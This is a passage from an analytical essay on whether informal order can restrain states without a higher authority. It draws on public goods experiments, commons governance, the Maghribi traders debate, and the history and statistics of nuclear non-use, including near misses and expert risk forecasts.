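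Reputation also requires a surprising amount of information. In some older models, a community can keep order even when people know almost nothing about one another, because any cheating sets off a general loss of trust that hurts everyone, including the cheat. Wolitzky argues that this no longer works once the model includes slight doubt about what kind of people the others are. Members then have to punish particular offenders, so they need to know who did what and tell one another. On eBay, one company keeps the record for everyone. Defenders of informal order could accept something similar between states, such as a body that collects and publishes evidence but has no power to punish, and still call the result informal.

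### Who pays for the punishment?

Punishing usually hurts the punisher too. Under the grim trigger, the victim's payoff also falls from R to P. A third party that joins in may lose trade or provoke the offender, while everyone benefits from the better behaviour, so each bystander would rather leave the punishing to someone else. *When Punishment Pays* describes this as a second-order free-rider problem: people who contribute to the common good but never punish should do better than people who do both, until nobody punishes and cooperation collapses too.

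Economists study the problem with a public goods game. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter, 2008) used a version in which each member of a group of four gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each member, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens but the group receives 1.6. If all four keep everything, each ends up with 20 tokens, and if all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32. In the version with punishment, the players then see what everybody gave and can fine one another, spending one token for every three they take away.

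A selfish player recovers the cost of a fine only if it leads the offender to contribute at least 2.5 tokens more while the two still share a group, since the punisher gets back 0.4 of each token. If they will never meet again, the punisher gets back nothing. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested this situation in 2002. According to Sigmund (2007), the players went through six rounds without punishment and then six with it, in new groups each time, knowing they would never meet the same person twice. Players still paid to fine others, even though only strangers could benefit if the offenders then behaved better. Contributions fell in the rounds without punishment and rose quickly once players could fine one another.

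In an earlier experiment with groups that stayed together, reported in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) found that 82.5 per cent of subjects contributed everything they had in the final round, when a selfish player would have given nothing. Herrmann and colleagues think that people fine free riders largely because they feel exploited and see a norm of fairness broken. If so, the second-order problem is less severe than the theory predicts, at least among people who can see what each of the others did and need only spend a few tokens. A government deciding whether to cut off a major supplier has much more to lose, and its own exporters will warn it about the losses.

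Punishment may also need several people to act together. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) ran games with groups of ten undergraduates in which punishment worked better the more members joined in. Players could message one another, and each group passed on its experience to the next through written advice or members who stayed on. Over these "generations", groups got better at coordinating punishment. This is a fair model of how states might develop a norm of enforcement, but it again relies on many rounds in which early failures did little damage.

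### Punishing the cooperators

Most of the early experiments took place in western Europe and the United States. Herrmann and colleagues ran theirs with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. Each group of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Many students fined people who had given at least as much as they had, which the researchers called antisocial punishment. It occurred in every city. It was rare in some, but in others students fined generous members about as heavily as free riders.

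| City | Average contribution without punishment (out of 20) | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

*Selected cities, from Herrmann and colleagues.*

The chance to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. The more antisocial punishment there was in a city, the less its students cooperated (the rank correlation was −0.90). Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. Students who were fined in one round tended to fine cooperators in the next, perhaps because they assumed the cooperators had fined them, though the game did not reveal who had punished whom. Some may also have resented people who made them look bad, or wanted to come out ahead.

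Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people more readily excused tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that informal sanctions and formal law probably complement each other, whereas many scholars had supposed that informal sanctions replace law where courts fail. The comparison covers students from 16 places, and countries with strong courts differ from the others in many ways, so it can't prove that courts make informal punishment work. But it is a reason to doubt that informal order will do well between states just because they have no law above them. If the results carry over to states, one that leads the punishment of a rule-breaker should expect retaliation, and should expect some bystanders to think the retaliation is deserved.

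People can also use fines to uphold a rule that hurts everyone. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports this effect in a game where contributing wastes resources. A strong habit of punishing deviation is therefore only as good as the norm it enforces. A military alliance, for example, could in principle punish a reluctant member to keep it in an arms race.

### When people know where the disaster begins

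All these games concern gradual losses, such as a smaller common pot. Some dangers instead have a threshold beyond which everyone suffers a sudden and severe loss. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether fear of such a threshold can make people cooperate without an enforcer, using 400 students at the University of Magdeburg. They had climate change in mind but did not tell the players, and they suggest the results also apply to antibiotic resistance and orbital debris.

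Each group had ten players. A player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips in total, every player lost €15. The players first announced a group target and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding. Then they all bought their chips at the same time, in a single round.

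With the threshold fixed at 150, a fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine had bought their shares, the tenth player would lose by holding back, because saving €6 would cost €15. In another version, the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and the players learned it only after buying their chips. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This was worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip paid, so a €1 chip returned €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to all ten players together. Everyone would have gained if everyone had bought the expensive chips, but each player did better by not buying them.

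Groups that knew the threshold avoided disaster 18 times out of 20. In half of these groups, the players knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and this made no significant difference. None of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold avoided disaster. Sixteen of them bought too few chips to have any chance, and the other four had at best a one-in-five chance.

When the players knew the threshold, 98 per cent of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they didn't, most bought fewer. In the version where only the threshold was uncertain, the average pledge was about 16 chips and the average purchase was about 8. Non-binding pledges worked well unless players had a reason to break them, which fits the mixed record of voluntary pledges between states. In each of the two groups that knew the threshold but failed to reach it, a single player bought far fewer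 chips than promised, and all ten members bore the loss.

More precise knowledge of a tipping point helps groups avoid disaster only if little uncertainty remains. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds in stages. No group avoided disaster when the threshold could lie anywhere between 140 and 160, but 40 per cent did when the range was 145 to 155.

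*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested 240 people in groups of six, under more favourable conditions than the earlier single-round game. They played ten rounds, saw what everyone had contributed, and could renew their pledges halfway through. With a known threshold of $120, their average chance of avoiding disaster was 90 per cent. With a threshold anywhere from $0 to $240, it was 42 per cent, much better than in the single-round game. Repetition may have helped, but so did the wider range, since any contribution reduced the risk of disaster. Players in both games gave up roughly 40 per cent of what they could have, but in the earlier game that was less than even the lowest possible threshold.

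Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups a surprise warning in round six. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 didn't help. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the average chance to 61 per cent, although with ten groups in each condition this could have been luck. Groups given the narrow warning could typically have made themselves entirely safe for $2 more per person, but only one in five did.

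With a new technology, the only way to find the threshold for disaster may be to cross it. The parties to an agreement then can't rely on fear of disaster to hold it together, so they have to impose penalties themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, whose members restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. Once most countries had joined, countries lost more by staying out than they gained. The members enforced the restrictions themselves, but the treaty specified when and how.

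### Villagers who policed themselves

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin described herders who ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding another animal, a process he called the tragedy of the commons. Bowles and Gintis note in *Homo reciprocans* (2002) that real herders and fishers frequently avoid it. The best-known field evidence comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who explained in *Governing the Commons* (1990) how some herders and fishers had done so, in a few cases for centuries.

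In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The rule was easy to check because everyone could count cows and haystacks. A local official fined those who exceeded their limit and kept half the money, so the fines paid for enforcement. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers drew lots for fishing sites each September and then moved one site along each day. Anyone who took the wrong site would meet the crew entitled to it, which had a strong reason to object.

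Ostrom found that long-lived arrangements of this kind had clear boundaries, rules that users could help to change, and monitors who answered to the users. Unlike the grim trigger, the penalties usually started small and rose with repeated offences. In terms of the model, the villagers could be lenient because q was high and T was low. An owner gained something from an extra cow, but not enough to justify a lifetime of bad relations with the neighbours. Lenient penalties also kept a mistake or a hungry year from destroying the whole arrangement.

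Ostrom also described failures, including Turkish fisheries where too many boats with different interests competed for the same fish. The successful Swiss villagers and Spanish irrigators lived under governments that let them make their own rules, and the irrigators of Valencia had their own water court. Their success is better evidence that people can govern themselves without detailed direction from above than that they can do without any authority in the background.

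### Did the Maghribi traders need courts?

The economic historian Avner Greif thought he had found a case much closer to pure informal order. The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants in the Muslim Mediterranean of the eleventh century. They shipped goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily lie about the price or keep part of the proceeds. On Greif's account, the traders wrote to one another about how agents behaved, and if an agent cheated one member of the group, the others would refuse to hire him, so he stood to lose far more than one employer's business.

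The traders could sometimes boycott rulers too. Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, an article about Greif's work, recounts how they responded to an extra tariff in Sicily by sending their goods to Tunisia instead. After a year, the ruler of Sicily dropped the tariff. This boycott was easier than most because the traders had another port to go to and the dispute was only about money.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, rejected Greif's account, arguing that none of his examples showed that a closed coalition had existed. Some of the traders had a network of trusted associates, but it had no clear membership and did not exclude outsiders. The traders also used courts to enforce agreements with their agents. Edwards and Ogilvie concluded that the traders combined reputation with law, much as European merchants did.

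Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that reputation within the group had been particularly important to the Maghribis, and the law to the merchants of Genoa. An earlier reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, reports that legal activity of any kind makes up less than 1 per cent of the content of the surviving documents, and that much of it was unrelated to trade. Greif (2012) also complained that Edwards and Ogilvie had made their evidence look stronger than it was by citing one legal case 13 times in 16 footnotes and referring to it in nine different ways.

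The two sides ended up closer than their tone suggests. Greif's summary of the dispute, *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, grants that courts and reputation both generally matter. It also quotes Edwards and Ogilvie as saying that the evidence is too thin to establish how much the courts mattered, and that the traders used them "as a last resort". Counting documents can't settle how much the courts mattered, because a court that people rarely use may still keep them honest. An agent who knew that a merchant could sue might behave well without either of them ever mentioning it in a letter. The same uncertainty affects any claim that order between states is purely informal, since a treaty or a court can influence behaviour without producing many cases.

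On either reading, the Maghribis are a poor model for a world with no authority at all. They had access to both Jewish and Muslim courts, even if they found them slow and badly informed. The case supports the more modest claim that merchants who passed on news and valued future business could do much of their trade without asking a judge to intervene.

### Where informal order has done well

The successes have four conditions in common: few actors, visible acts, repeated dealings and violations that the others can bear.

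When there are fewer actors, it is easier to know who did what, and there are fewer people who might behave strangely. Wolitzky points out that most repeated-game models assume that every player is rational, which is hard to believe of a large society. If each actor has a 1 per cent chance per year of ignoring all consequences, ten actors will get through a year without such an incident about 90 per cent of the time, but a thousand almost never will.

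Visibility matters just as much, and laboratory experiments tend to make informal order look more effective than it is because violations are easy to see. In the public goods games, players saw exactly how many tokens everyone contributed, so the only doubt was whether anyone would punish. The fishers of Alanya could also spot violations easily, because a crew would notice another boat in its place. A state that suspects a secret weapons programme has to rely on satellite pictures, defectors and guesswork, and even an accurate accusation may fail to convince the third parties whose help it needs.

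Repeated dealings give people something to lose only if they expect those dealings to continue. A government that fears it will fall within the year is like a player in the last round. So is one that believes a new weapon will put it permanently ahead, because it will no longer need its rivals' cooperation. In the model, such a government has a high T and a low d, and the table at the start shows how quickly that combination makes deterrence impossible.

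The need for violations to be bearable is easy to overlook because they are bearable in almost every example. The villager with too many cows, the dishonest agent and the student who kept all 20 tokens did limited damage, and the people they wronged could still complain, warn others and impose a penalty. The formula for q assumes this, but a violation that disabled the punishers would push q towards zero, even if everyone had clearly foreseen it.

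## Did informal restraint prevent nuclear war, or was it luck?

A nuclear attack is far from bearable, and after Hiroshima and Nagasaki many people concluded that informal order could not prevent another. They expected either international control of the bomb or nuclear war, and so far they have been wrong. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This is the best single piece of evidence for muddling through, but its strength depends on whether restraint produced the result.

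### International control or war

In 1946 the Federation of American Scientists published *One World or None*, a short book in which Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and others described the bomb and argued for international control. The political theorist James Burnham argued in 1947 that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire with a monopoly on them, according to Jebari and Adler (2025) in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1950 that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government.

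The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow made the prediction with the shortest deadline. In a speech to American scientists in December 1960, he said it was certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race went on and more countries joined it.

Governments had already tried to agree on international control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Its inspectors could enter any country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Once the system was running, the United States would give up its bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing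 ones, then work out the controls. The veto would stay.

Each government wanted the other to go first. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the Americans still had the bomb, and the United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. In December 1946 the commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was useless without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

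Several rival states have kept nuclear weapons for decades without using them, a possibility that Burnham and Russell left out. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), an essay on nuclear strategy, notes how common the early fears were and how differently things turned out. Snow's prediction is harder to judge because it applied to a world without any agreed restrictions, but most countries accepted a partial test ban in 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. One can also argue that the predictions were only early. Jebari and Adler still expect some world system of governance to emerge over the next century or two, and cite the political scientist Alexander Wendt's guess that a world state will arrive within about 200 years.

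### Why a victim can still punish

Informal order breaks down if a violation disables the people who would punish it. A surprise nuclear attack could do this, so nuclear states keep some of their weapons where an attacker cannot destroy them, mostly on submarines and mobile launchers. These weapons, which strategists call a secure second-strike force, would let even a devastated country hit back.

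Such a force is hard to destroy completely. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. The attacker should expect five to survive, and if the missiles' fates are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Even at 98 per cent per missile, that chance is only about 13 per cent. One surviving missile could destroy a city, and a submarine that the attacker can't find may carry many. The temptation T in the repeated game almost disappears, because an attack would no longer leave the attacker better off. Deterrence of this kind works only while a disarming strike remains unreliable.

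Supporters of "nuclear revolution" theory hold that nuclear weapons make states more cautious in every crisis. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who called nuclear weapons "the ultimate deterrent", but finds that scholars agree on little about how nuclear crises work. Robert Jervis, another leading theorist of the nuclear revolution, wrote of "great security and enormous insecurity", a phrase that Defense Priorities, an American think tank, uses to explain why nuclear war is always possible but very unlikely.

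Deterrence has not always stopped nuclear-armed states from fighting each other. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in the mountains near Kargil in 1999. India and Pakistan fought again in 2025, in what *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) lists as the first large-scale aerial combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear-armed states. None of these conflicts went nuclear, so deterrence may have kept them small, but any fighting of this kind gives commanders chances to misread one another.

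Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard, also says a leader might choose to use nuclear weapons first if they thought that an enemy attack was already on its way, that the regime would fall without nuclear use, or that a small strike would frighten the enemy into stopping. The threat of retaliation is weakest against a leader who expects to lose everything anyway. In 2022, according to Bunn, American agencies saw a 50 per cent chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea.

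### Restraint toward countries that could not retaliate

Nuclear states have also refrained from using nuclear weapons against enemies that had none, which fear of nuclear retaliation can't explain. The United States did not use them in Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, apparently without expecting a nuclear response.

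Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, attributes much of this to a nuclear taboo, a widely shared belief that using these weapons is wrong. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), she traced how American officials discussed them in successive wars and found that nuclear options that had seemed open during the Korean War later seemed unthinkable. Some of the best evidence comes from people who disliked the taboo. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they somehow had to destroy it. They would probably not have discussed this if the taboo had put no pressure on them.

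Officials also had practical reasons for holding back. Korea and Vietnam offered few targets that suited an atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union might have responded on behalf of an ally. American scientists who studied the use of small nuclear weapons in Vietnam for the Pentagon during the war concluded that they would do little good there and might invite similar attacks on American bases. An official who found the weapons both useless and repugnant would have held back for either reason alone.

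Surveys give mixed evidence of how strong the taboo is today. In a UMass Amherst survey, 83 per cent of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area full of civilians. But when Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a specific case in a 2017 study, most approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. People who endorse a rule in general may abandon it in a war if they think following it would get more of their own side killed. That matters less if leaders hold the taboo more firmly than voters do, but the taboo is still a poor safeguard on its own.

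### What treaties and hotlines added

Formal agreements have slowed the spread of the bomb, made arsenals more predictable and given leaders a way to talk. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and partly because powerful states put pressure on countries that sought the bomb. Arsenals have also shrunk by more than 80 per cent, from a Cold War peak that Bostrom puts at 70,000 warheads to 12,241 today (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025).

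During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct teletype link, the hotline, the following year. A binding treaty in 1972 strictly limited missile defences, so that each side remained vulnerable to retaliation, and barred interference with the satellites each used to count the other's weapons. Because the treaty protected the conditions for deterrence, it would be arbitrary to credit either the treaty or the threat of retaliation with all of the resulting restraint.

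From 1945 until the hotline and the partial test ban of 1963, the nuclear powers had almost no formal agreements about their weapons, and they still avoided nuclear war. Formal governance was therefore not necessary to prevent one in those 18 years. But the same years included the Berlin crisis of 1961, when Kennedy's advisers briefed him on a nuclear first strike, and the Cuban crisis a year later. No later crisis between the superpowers seems to have been as dangerous. The agreements may be the reason, but it may also be that both sides had become frightened, or that their submarines had made a first strike hopeless.

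Nobody can rerun history without the treaties to see whether nuclear war would have followed. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* notes that historians have read millions of pages on the First World War without agreeing on what caused it, and that explaining a war that never happened is even harder. It concludes that we don't really know why there has been no thermonuclear war. That is probably too pessimistic about the individual causes, since records show that some leaders feared retaliation and some officials felt constrained by the taboo. But it is right that we don't know how much each cause mattered.

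### Three near misses

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was overheated, its batteries were running down, and it had lost contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain thought that war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on B-59, helped to calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Other veterans have disputed parts of this account, including how close the captain came to firing. The other Soviet submarines nearby also carried a nuclear torpedo each, but they did not have Arkhipov on board.

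On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) explains that an operator had mistakenly connected a tape of simulated attack data to the live system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. NORAD then moved its testing to a separate site. The next June the screens showed missiles again, this time because of a faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents. The system constantly sent out test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

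Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow on 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov was supposed to report what the system showed. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he did not believe anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radars later detected nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Petrov said afterwards that his colleagues on other shifts were professional soldiers who would have passed on the warning.

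### Luck or good safeguards?

Scott Sagan went through American military records for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that accidents of this kind were a normal result of running a complicated system at high speed. Extra safety devices did not always help, because each one added new ways to fail. In one of his examples, from the Cuban crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm rang the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. Sagan also found that military organisations tended to play down such events, so they learned less from them than they could have.

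Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar of nuclear weapons at Sciences Po in Paris, argues that we should talk of luck when disaster was avoided for reasons other than the controls meant to prevent it. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, notes that political and military leaders have long admitted luck's role, while scholars have failed to account for it. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary during the Cuban crisis, said for example that both sides "absolutely lucked out" (quoted by Hatfield in *Luck in war*). Pelopidas's earlier article *The unbearable lightness of luck* warns that overconfidence in control is dangerous, and that it may grow now that the last senior witness of the Cuban crisis has died. Chatham House makes a similar argument from declassified documents and interviews, which show that individuals have several times prevented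 disaster by disobeying protocol.

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais rejects this reading in *"On the brink"—really?* (2017). He examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and concluded that the people in charge had nearly always been prudent and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". The false alarms support him up to a point. In 1979 the computers warned of an attack but the satellites and radars showed none, which is how the safeguards were supposed to work. If Petrov had passed on the warning in 1983, the radars would still have shown nothing, and an attack would have required his superiors to believe the warning and a Soviet leader to give the order.

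Overlapping safeguards are very effective if they fail independently. Three checks that each fail once in a hundred times would all fail together only once in a million. But a crisis can weaken all of them at once, because everyone from the radar operator to the president half expects an attack. If each check then failed one time in five, all three would fail together once in 125 times. Most false alarms have come in quiet times, when the one-in-a-million figure may be roughly right, but the ones to worry about are those that come in a crisis.

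*Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* counts 1,152 false alarms of a nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984, or 144 a year. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of starting a war, together they added about 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk, which is little cause for concern. If the chance was one in ten thousand, they added about 1.4 percentage points, which is a serious danger. We can't work out from the number of alarms which figure is closer to the truth.

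If each of Tertrais's 49 cases carried the same chance of nuclear war, that chance was probably below about 6 per cent, because a higher one would have left less than a 5 per cent chance of avoiding war in all 49. But even a 1 per cent chance in each case would add up to about 0.7 per cent a year over the period he studied, so incidents that are each unlikely to lead to war can still be too dangerous if they happen often enough.

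Tertrais and Pelopidas also disagree over how to classify people like Petrov and Arkhipov. Tertrais can count their behaviour as prudence, which was a fairly dependable safeguard if most officers would have done the same. Pelopidas can reply that no institution had arranged for those two men to be there. Who is right depends on what other officers would have done in their place. Petrov doubted that his colleagues would have acted as he did, which supports Pelopidas, although he may have underrated them when telling his own story.

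Kennedy thought the chance of war in 1962 was "between one in three and even". Stigler (2016) recalls this estimate in *The Danger of False Peril* before asking how serious the threat really was. Kennedy was guessing without knowing about the nuclear torpedoes, which should have raised his estimate, or how anxious Khrushchev was to find a way out, which should have lowered it.

### What 81 years without an attack can prove

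The record itself gives another way to estimate the risk. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened. If it has happened in s out of n years, the chance that it happens next year is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With no nuclear attack in 81 years, this gives 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent. The rule assumes that, before seeing any evidence, we considered every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. This is a strange assumption, because it implies a 50 per cent chance of an attack in the first year. Another standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high risks, lowers the estimate to 0.6 per cent.

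A high yearly risk is also hard to reconcile with the record. If the risk is p every year, the chance of 81 years without an attack is (1 − p)⁸¹. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3.6 per cent, so 3.6 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly risk. Anything below it fits the record reasonably well, as the table shows.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no attack in the past 81 years | Chance of no attack in the next 100 |
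|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 90% |
| 0.35% | 75% | 70% |
| 1% | 44% | 37% |
| 1.2% | 38% | 30% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 3% |

The record of no nuclear war so far is about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent as if it is 1 per cent. If the two figures seemed equally likely at the start, the record raises the probability of the lower one to about 68 per cent. That is some evidence for the defenders of muddling through, but it leaves a one-in-three chance that the risk is ten times higher. Over a century, a constant yearly risk of 0.1 per cent gives about a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, while 1 per cent gives about 63 per cent.

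Uncertainty about the rate makes the long run look a little better than Laplace's 1.2 per cent suggests. If the risk stayed at 1.2 per cent every year for a century, the chance of avoiding an attack would be 30 per cent. Averaging over all the rates that Laplace's rule allows for raises that chance to 82/182, or 45 per cent, because each further year without an attack would be a reason to lower the estimate for the next year.

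These calculations all assume that every year carried the same risk, but the risk clearly varied. If Kennedy was right, 1962 was more dangerous than several quiet decades combined. Suppose almost all the danger came from three crises, and the world survived all three. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/5 chance of disaster in the next such crisis, and the number of quiet years in between hardly matters. How often such crises will come depends on politics, and we can't infer it from the record of non-use.

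We should also be careful about crediting nuclear weapons with preventing another world war. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) modelled the wars of 1823 to 2003 as if the risk had never changed. Most simulated histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the decades after 1940, so the long peace could be an ordinary lull. The same model gives a 43 per cent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Deterrence may still have made a difference, but there have been too few wars to tell.

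### The people who are not here to count

Data on past wars may be biased because only survivors can collect it. Similarly, a study of old bankers who took wild risks would make those risks look safe, because it would miss everyone who went bankrupt. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) ignores this problem for wars before 1960, when no conflict was likely to affect all of humanity, but warns that the risk of such a conflict has been considerably higher since.

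In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the extreme version of this problem the "anthropic shadow". Nobody can look back on a catastrophe that left no observers, so the past will always look free of such events, however likely they were. For example, suppose a disaster had a 50 per cent chance of happening and people had a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 100 worlds, 50 escape the disaster, 5 suffer it and survive, and 45 are left empty. The disaster appears in only 5 of the 55 histories that still have observers, or 9 per cent, so those observers might badly underestimate the danger.

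The philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that this should change our estimates. He argues that our survival was more likely if the risk was low than if it was high, so we should treat it as evidence of low risk in the ordinary way, as in the calculation with 0.1 and 1 per cent. His opponents can reply that people who exist could not have observed anything else, so their survival is no evidence about the risk. The disagreement depends on whether our own existence can count as evidence, which philosophers have debated for decades in other puzzles without agreement.

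For nuclear war the dispute matters less than it may seem, because most nuclear wars would leave plenty of people to record them. Suppose a war would have left today's population at 60 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, 57 per cent of the people who might be alive today would look back on 81 years without a war; at 0.1 per cent, 95 per cent would. Someone who accepts the anthropic shadow should therefore still consider the record about 1.7 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one, compared with 2.1 times on the ordinary calculation. The shadow hardly affects smaller events. If a country had destroyed a single city since 1945, almost everyone would still be here, so the absence of any such attack is evidence of restraint.

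Survivorship bias is much stronger for a technology that could kill everyone, because no one would be left to record the disaster. Someone who accepts this argument would find little reassurance in a clean record and would have to judge the risk from accidents that stopped short of disaster.

### What experts and forecasters expect

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists so far. The median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045 was 5 per cent among 110 experts and 1 per cent among 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Over about 20 years, these estimates amount to annual risks of 0.25 and 0.05 per cent. If the same risk continued, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a century would be 77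 per cent on the experts' figure and 95 per cent on the superforecasters'.

These risks are well below Laplace's 1.2 per cent, but they are for a much larger event than a single nuclear attack. Even 10 million deaths is less than 1 per cent of Bostrom's threshold for catastrophe. The closest match to that threshold comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament that Williams and colleagues also report. Twelve specialists gave a median probability of 8 per cent that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 88 superforecasters gave a median of 4 per cent.

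Earlier experts were often more pessimistic. In 2005 the median respondent to a survey by Senator Richard Lugar put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20 per cent, and none occurred. That outcome doesn't refute a 20 per cent forecast, but it gives no reason to trust it. During the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, the forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent, which they thought similar to the yearly risk in the Cold War. They thought such a war would most likely start through an accident or a false alarm.

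A median forecast can hide enormous disagreement. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated a person's chance of dying in the next month from a Russian nuclear weapon detonated over London. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest. There have been too few nuclear wars for forecasters to practise on, and skill at predicting elections and oil prices may not carry over.

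Recent expert opinion is fairly pessimistic. In a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists at the end of 2025, 22 per cent expected a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon within ten years (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, *Welcome to 2036*, 2026). This isn't the same as a 22 per cent chance, since most of the others may have thought it unlikely but possible. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists displayed its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight in its *November 2026* issue, but the clock is a symbolic warning with no probability attached. Wheeler and Williams give a more specific reason for concern in *Surviving the Unmanageable*, that crises may now involve more nuclear powers and less familiar technologies than those Cold War leaders learned to manage.

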